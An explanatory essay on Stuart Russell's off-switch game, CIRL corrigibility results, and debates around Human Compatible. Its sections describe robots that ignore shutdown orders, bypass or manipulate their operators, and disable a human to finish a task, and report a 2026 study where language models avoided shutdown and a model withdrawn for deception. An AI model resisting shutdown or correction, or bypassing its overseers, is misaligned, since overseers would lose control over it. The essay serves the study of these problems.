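One reply is that a robot with a correct model ends up resisting only mistaken orders, so its declining deference does no harm. The example roughly supports this. If the probability of harm is 1% and the human errs 5% of the time, she will press the switch in 5.9% of cases, and 84% of those presses will be mistakes. Her average payoff is 9.7 with a robot that ignores her and about 9.4 with one that obeys. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that a robot acting on an imperfect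 human's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions.

The blogger Scott Alexander published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the alternatives zero probability. Even if the prior left out people's exact preferences, it might include a close substitute that gave them 99.9% of the possible benefit, which would probably still be far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought that any learning rule anyone could currently write down would settle on something far from what people want. Alexander thought their disagreement depended on whether a robot could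 end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct.

Russell's 99.9% is a generous assumption because it measures how well people fare, and a reward function that looks nearly right can still leave them very badly off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can happen when the function omits just one thing people care about.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave a concrete case of a wrong model. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot counts the −50 as +54. It doesn't know that such an error is possible. Suppose the error has occurred and the risky action really would cost 50:

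1. The human recommends the safe action.
2. The robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it puts her advice down to a random slip and starts on the risky action.
3. She orders it to shut down before any harm is done.
4. By the robot's reckoning, shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. It carries on, and she loses 50.

The robot is still uncertain about what she wants, but every possibility it considers favours the risky action. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so she would do better never to turn the robot on.

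Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This gives her 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The fix fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can order a shutdown, because the faulty robot will take it. Giving the robot enough reward to make up for what it loses by shutting down is no more dependable. In Carey's examples, this works if taking that route slightly lowers the robot's reward and fails if it slightly raises it.

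The numbers are invented, but the logic is sound. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has the right prior and the right reward function, and people most need an off switch when one of these is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that still works when the rest of the system is badly mistaken. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thought a CIRL system could meet these requirements but did not build one.

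Six years later, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out when a CIRL robot does respect shutdown. They call a robot "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever, given what the human can observe, carrying on would be worse for her. They prove that a CIRL robot meets this standard under four conditions:

- It has learned her values by the time it must decide.
- Its decision to shut down actually takes effect.
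- She never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
- It knows everything she has observed.

Shutdown alignment doesn't require obedience, since a robot could ignore a human's orders and still stop at the right times. To guarantee that the robot also obeys a human who requests a shutdown whenever one is needed, Carey and Everitt add three more conditions. The robot must not shut down every time, shutting it down must do no harm on average, and it must remain unsure enough of her values that a request to stop could always be right. This last condition is in tension with the first of their earlier conditions, that the robot knows her values. Carey and Everitt say the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

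They also show how a CIRL robot can do harm when it has a wrong belief about the human. An operator wants option 0, 1 or 2, and the robot can either leave her alone or manipulate her, which it expects will shift her answer by one. Manipulation brings a slight benefit, so the robot manipulates her and then corrects for the expected shift. If her answer didn't in fact shift, the correction makes the robot choose wrongly every time, for an expected value of −2/3. A robot that left her alone and did as she said would get +2/3, whether or not manipulation would have shifted her answer.

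### When the human and the robot see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files from a human's computer. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

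| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so she refuses with 1.0 and agrees with 2.0, for an expected value of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from its question that the code is modern, and she refuses if she has version 1.0. This raises the expected value to 7/4, the most they can achieve. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human whose payoff it shares, and in one of the four cases it does something she would have stopped.

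Giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. If she sees the whole number, it should wait for only one of the two types of code, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. In other games, giving the assistant less information also makes it wait less.

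Communication solves the problem if the assistant can report everything it has observed. In the file example, it would name the type of code and let her decide, which is worth 2. But limited communication can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues argue that it matters when the assistant bypasses the human, even though it does so only when that raises her expected payoff, because the payoff may not include everything she cares about. Their model also keeps the original theorem's assumption that consulting her does not itself reduce the payoff, and they credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the theorem needs it. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of harm, even a perfect human adds only 0.2 to the expected payoff, so the robot would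 not consult her if doing so reduced the payoff by more than that.

### Making the robot value the switch itself

A robot in the off-switch game leaves the switch alone only because it expects a better outcome that way. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about the consequences of this, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines its assumptions. One is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with a shutdown button. Given five more familiar assumptions, such an agent will try to keep people from pressing the button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if they don't press it. If it prefers being shut down, it will press the button itself.

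Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, in effect gives up that assumption. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, ranked in this order:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights chosen so that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game like the one Garber and colleagues studied, the agent's best policy is always to wait, whatever each side can see and even if the human makes mistakes. Deference no longer depends on how much the agent has left to learn, so it doesn't fade as the agent learns more.

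Nayebi proves that a fully corrigible agent can still leave people worse off, so the guarantee of benefit also needs a human who shuts the agent down whenever continuing would be worse. In practice, developers would have to train the agent to recognise deference, honesty and the rest, and a further theorem bounds the harm that errors in that training can do over many rounds. But the theorem requires each safety margin to exceed an allowance for future rewards, and with the weights in the required order, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9. The agent would have to value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, which rules out almost any long-term planning.

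The two approaches can be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. In this case, the human sends a shutdown command along with her preferences, and the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. Non-Archimedean utilities can rank one good strictly above another, so that no amount of the lower-ranked good makes up for losing the higher-ranked one.

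Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make a system worse at its job. An assistant that waits for approval before every action is one example. Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as serious as those who raise it believe. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but an agent may have many goals, and a catastrophe would frustrate some of them.

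The evidence from real systems is limited. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told exactly how to shut themselves down. The tasks were harmless, and the three most capable models date from 2025. The results suggest that clear instructions matter a lot, but they don't test Russell's idea, because these models weren't built to be uncertain about their objectives and to learn them from people.

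It is also unclear how often a machine would have the kind of uncertainty the theorem requires. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that in practice most systems act as if their goals were settled, though it acknowledges rival views.

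## What did Human Compatible argue, and how did critics answer it?

The first edition of Russell's textbook with Norvig, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" It mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he thought the question in that title might be the most important one facing humanity. He tried to answer it in the book, which came out in October 2019. He wrote it for general readers but also hoped to persuade AI researchers to rethink their basic assumptions.

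### What the book proposes

Russell writes that AI researchers have always called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them, an approach he calls the standard model. He had noted in 2015 that economics and operations research work the same way, and in the book he adds control engineers, who minimise a cost, and statisticians, who minimise a loss. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the model's drawback in 1960, after a program had learned to play checkers far better than its creator. He warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be very sure they have given it the right purpose.

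In 2014 Russell had asked for intelligence aligned with human values. A reader could take this to mean that designers should work out the right values and build them in, and the book rejects that plan. Nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarised his reasoning. The book therefore changes the definition of success. A beneficial machine is one whose actions are likely to achieve our objectives, and those objectives stay in us, so the machine never has a complete copy. Russell restates the resulting three principles in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

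1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

The principles are guidance for developers, who are not meant to program them into the machine as rules. Preferences here include everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Because the machine's only objective is to satisfy those preferences, it has no reason to preserve itself except to be useful to people.

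Russell chose the word "preferences" to correct a misunderstanding. In economics and AI, "value" means roughly the same as utility, which can measure how much someone wants anything "from pizza to paradise". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas, so many readers thought he wanted to install a moral code in machines. Russell answers that putting in values is the mistake he wants to avoid, since getting them slightly wrong could be catastrophic. Gardels reprints this answer in *Human-Compatible AI*, an article for the magazine Noema.

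Human Compatible also claims that machines uncertain about our objectives will "necessarily defer to humans", ask permission and allow people to switch them off. The off-switch theorem supports this only under conditions that may not hold, such as the machine having a correct prior. A machine would be "provably beneficial" if someone could prove that people should expect to be better off with it. Such a proof would need assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences and what the machine can learn, and engineers would have to show that the machine they built had the objective in the proof. The proofs Russell and his colleagues have published are about simplified games.

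Russell changed what his own textbook teaches. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* says there is good reason to think the standard model is inadequate. Russell and Norvig give the example of a chess machine whose only objective is to win. It might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, and they note that this would be perfectly logical given the objective.

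### Would an intelligent machine know better?

Several reviewers doubted that a machine could be both brilliant and obtuse. In one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent climate system is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. In another, a machine asphyxiates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the ethicist David Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in the second machine and was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would arrive.

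In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an essay first published in The New York Times, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) objected to the idea of a "pure" intelligence that keeps a computer's speed and precision but has no human limitations. She argued that in people, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self. She thought that a generally intelligent machine would likewise develop its objectives along with its other qualities by living in human society, and that common sense and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She conceded that she couldn't prove this.

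Russell had already answered a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell agreed that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well, but argued that it would have no reason to avoid them if they weren't part of its objective. He relied on what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. For example, a self-driving car will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

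The thesis only establishes what is possible, so Mitchell could accept it and still maintain that the machines people actually build will absorb decent values as they learn. She and Russell both think that nobody can simply insert the right objective and that machines will have to acquire it from people, but they disagree about whether this will happen without a special design. Some evidence since then favours Russell. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. The model had not learned to behave well as it became more capable, even though it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

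Mitchell also thought general AI was many decades away, if not centuries. Russell guessed that superintelligent AI might come within his children's lifetime, in remarks at a World Economic Forum meeting that he thought were off the record. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, recounts that a newspaper published his guess within two hours. Russell's case for starting early didn't depend on the date. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

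### The robot that fetches coffee

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador raised a different objection in *Scientific American* in 2019, arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Their article led to a long public argument on Facebook, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

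Russell replied by reducing his 2014 argument about self-preservation to a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

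Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button led to a 5% chance of failure, it would be worth only 0.95, and the robot would not press it. LeCun answered that any sensible designer would add a safeguard. With a penalty of 10 for disabling a human, for example, pressing the button would be worth −9. Both replies work in the toy problem, but they only stop the robot from pressing the button. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This would hurt nobody, so it would avoid the penalty and be worth the full 1, but Russell pointed out that people want to prevent this too.

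LeCun's better argument was that designers don't have to foresee everything if they can change the objective when something goes wrong. Societies do this constantly through laws, and he thought it would be easier with machines because people can edit their objectives directly. Facebook, for example, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. But the example supported LeCun's argument equally well, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. Russell then cited fossil-fuel companies, describing them as maximisers of a fixed objective that had outwitted everyone trying to correct them.

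By the end LeCun thought they might agree that designers can't predict every consequence of an objective and must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something both dangerous and impossible to modify. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, since each was trained in advance and then carried out its task. AI agents have since made that objection outdated. His point about being able to update objectives still matters, and OpenAI's decision in 2026 is an example of a developer catching a fault in time.

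Social media is also the book's main example of harm that has already happened. Russell argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change their users, because people with extreme views are easier to predict, and he blames them in part for the resurgence of fascism. Scott Alexander disputed this in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020). He cited a study that found no increase in support for right-wing populism from social media, and others suggesting that YouTube's recommendations don't naturally radicalise viewers, but noted that earlier versions of the algorithm may have been worse. Russell's mechanism is plausible for any system that is rewarded for clicks and can influence people, but he presents its political effects as far better established than they were.

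### Can the proposal work with deep learning?

The three principles assume that designers choose a machine's objective. But developers of language models choose a training objective, such as predicting the next word, and training then adjusts a large neural network until it does this well. If the finished network has goals, the developers did not specify them. Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody knows whether these models reason, whether they have learned internal goals, or what those goals might be.

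This makes his remedy hard to apply. Engineers can give a system such as AssistanceZero a separate output for its beliefs about the goal. With a network trained on text, they would first have to find out whether it has any such beliefs and whether those beliefs guide what it does.

In a talk in April 2023, Russell considered whether a system that learns to imitate people might pick up human goals and turn out aligned by luck. He didn't find this reassuring, because many human goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the person who has them. A machine that copied them exactly would want its owner's coffee for itself, the mistake he had warned of in 2015.

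Alexander's review raises the older problem of how to choose the machine's prior. In an example from the book, a robot has excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when she really values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that did not account for the day of the week could not learn this. If it fitted a single price to one observation a day, it would get (2 × 80 + 5 × 12) / 7, or about 31 cents, which is wrong every day. But a robot that treated every conceivable distinction as equally likely to matter would learn only what she wanted at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January while standing in her bedroom. Alexander quotes Russell's admission that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this, and his assurance that the general idea fits current thinking about machine learning. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

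Deep learning may help here, because neural networks are good at discovering which distinctions matter without a list from their designers. But nobody can then inspect the machine to see which possibilities it has ruled out, and the theory's guarantees hold only if it has not ruled out the true one.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that AI has to replace part of its foundations and many of the methods built on them. He expects several breakthroughs before machines reach superhuman intelligence. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he predicted that the standard model would become less and less tenable in real applications, which would give developers a reason to switch. So far, they have mostly kept improving the kind of system he wants to replace.

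### Whose preferences?

The Times's reviewer, James McConnachie, found the book's technical parts too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. The second complaint applies most strongly to cases where people disagree with one another.

Russell reports that one critic asked what gave well-off, white, male Western scientists like him the right to determine how machines encode human values. He replies that he isn't choosing any values. A machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions in all, and he thinks this is not too much to ask when Facebook already maintains more than two billion profiles. The comparison shows that a company can store that many models, but predicting which life someone would prefer is much harder than predicting what they will click on.

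The machine must still decide what to do when people want different things. Gardels had argued in Noema that no set of values suits all peoples, and Russell wrote to him that a simple utilitarian machine would handle this by adding up everyone's utilities and choosing the action with the highest total. An action that affected only Chinese people, or only Americans, would reflect that group's preferences. If an action affected both groups, trade-offs would be necessary whether an AI system, the United Nations or God made the choice.

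Adding people's utilities together is hard because behaviour doesn't reveal their scale. Suppose a village must choose between a park and a car park. Ann's utility is 3 for the park and 0 for the car park, while Bob's is 0 for the park and 2 for the car park. The park wins by 3 to 2. If Bob's numbers are doubled, the car park wins by 4 to 3, yet Bob would make all the same choices as before. His choices therefore can't show which scale to use, so somebody has to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's.

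Maximizing the total can also require things that Russell would not accept. He told Gardels that your right to life outweighs a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you. A plain sum sets no such limit on the weight of a belief. If a killing takes 1,000 units from the victim and gives a million believers 0.01 each, the total rises by 9,000. The book, however, apparently doesn't propose a plain sum. According to *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a reader's post from October 2019, its proposal would give people less weight when their beliefs fit reality badly, and might reduce the weight of motives such as envy. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are moral judgments, and Russell adopted the word "preferences" partly to keep such judgments out.

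Russell's defence is that the stakes differ. A moral dilemma has good arguments on both sides, so a machine could resolve most of them wrongly without causing a catastrophe, whereas human survival is not a dilemma. This is a good reason to work on control first, but it offers less to people whose interests are repeatedly outweighed when the machine adds up everyone's.

### Does behaviour show what people want?

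Even one person's behaviour becomes harder to interpret once the learner allows for mistakes. A man who keeps smoking may prefer to smoke and be acting rationally, or he may prefer to stop and be failing. Given how rational he is, the learner could infer what he wants, and vice versa, but it can observe only that he smokes.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is referenced in Lucas Perry's *AI Alignment Podcast* interview with Russell about the book. Any behaviour that fits a perfectly rational person with one reward function also fits a perfectly irrational person with the opposite one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help, because absurd explanations can be about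 as simple as the right one. The learner needs assumptions about human minds that don't come from the behaviour.

Russell plans to draw them from the scientific study of how people think and where they go wrong. That should rule out the perfectly irrational smoker, and it would let the machine give weight to the man's repeated statements that he wants to quit. The plan is less helpful when preferences change. A machine that lives alongside people will influence what they want, and *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* identifies the direction of that influence as an open challenge for the book's approach. The machine can't simply consult a person's preferences if its action would change them.

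In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI should be aligned with human preferences at all. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it, and that some values can't be put on one scale. For example, someone may be unable to rank a life as a doctor against a life as a violinist. A slightly higher salary for the violinist doesn't settle the choice, as it would if she valued the two lives exactly equally. A utility function can't express this, because it assigns each life a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable in the first place.

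They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, as a good assistant or a good doctor does, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. A defender of Russell could answer that his "preferences" are broad enough to include people's views about fairness and about how an assistant should behave. That answers the complaint that preferences are selfish or shallow, but not the one about the doctor and the violinist. The machine would also still have to infer standards that, under the critics' proposal, people would agree on openly.

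### Russell in late 2026

When OpenAI scrapped its model, Russell said "I think it's about time", The Information reported in October 2026. In the same interview, he reportedly regretted the term he had used in 2014. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the conversation, he thinks the term has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want. He considers such a machine unattainable, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

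Russell had changed his wording more than his view. In the 2019 argument with LeCun, he had already written that there was "no hope" of working out the right value function in advance and putting it into the machine. He also explained why the standard model had served researchers well for so long. A laboratory robot that can only drive to the lift or greet a visitor can do so little that its designers can foresee most of what a command will lead to, but they can no longer do this when the same kind of system acts in the wider world.

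InternetUA also reports that he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development. He wanted governments to certify models before companies could sell them, as they do with airliners.

In November Russell repeated the book's central idea to the Estonian broadcaster ERR, proposing that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals. According to Daily Baltic's summary of the interview, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he also warned that chatbots learn to please their users and may tell them what they want to hear. He added that when a system lacks information, it should put humanity's interests before those of the individual user.

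He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, which he thought difficult but necessary. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. This is closer to Carey's separate shutdown module than to the off-switch game, since it would have to work on a machine with strong incentives to resist.
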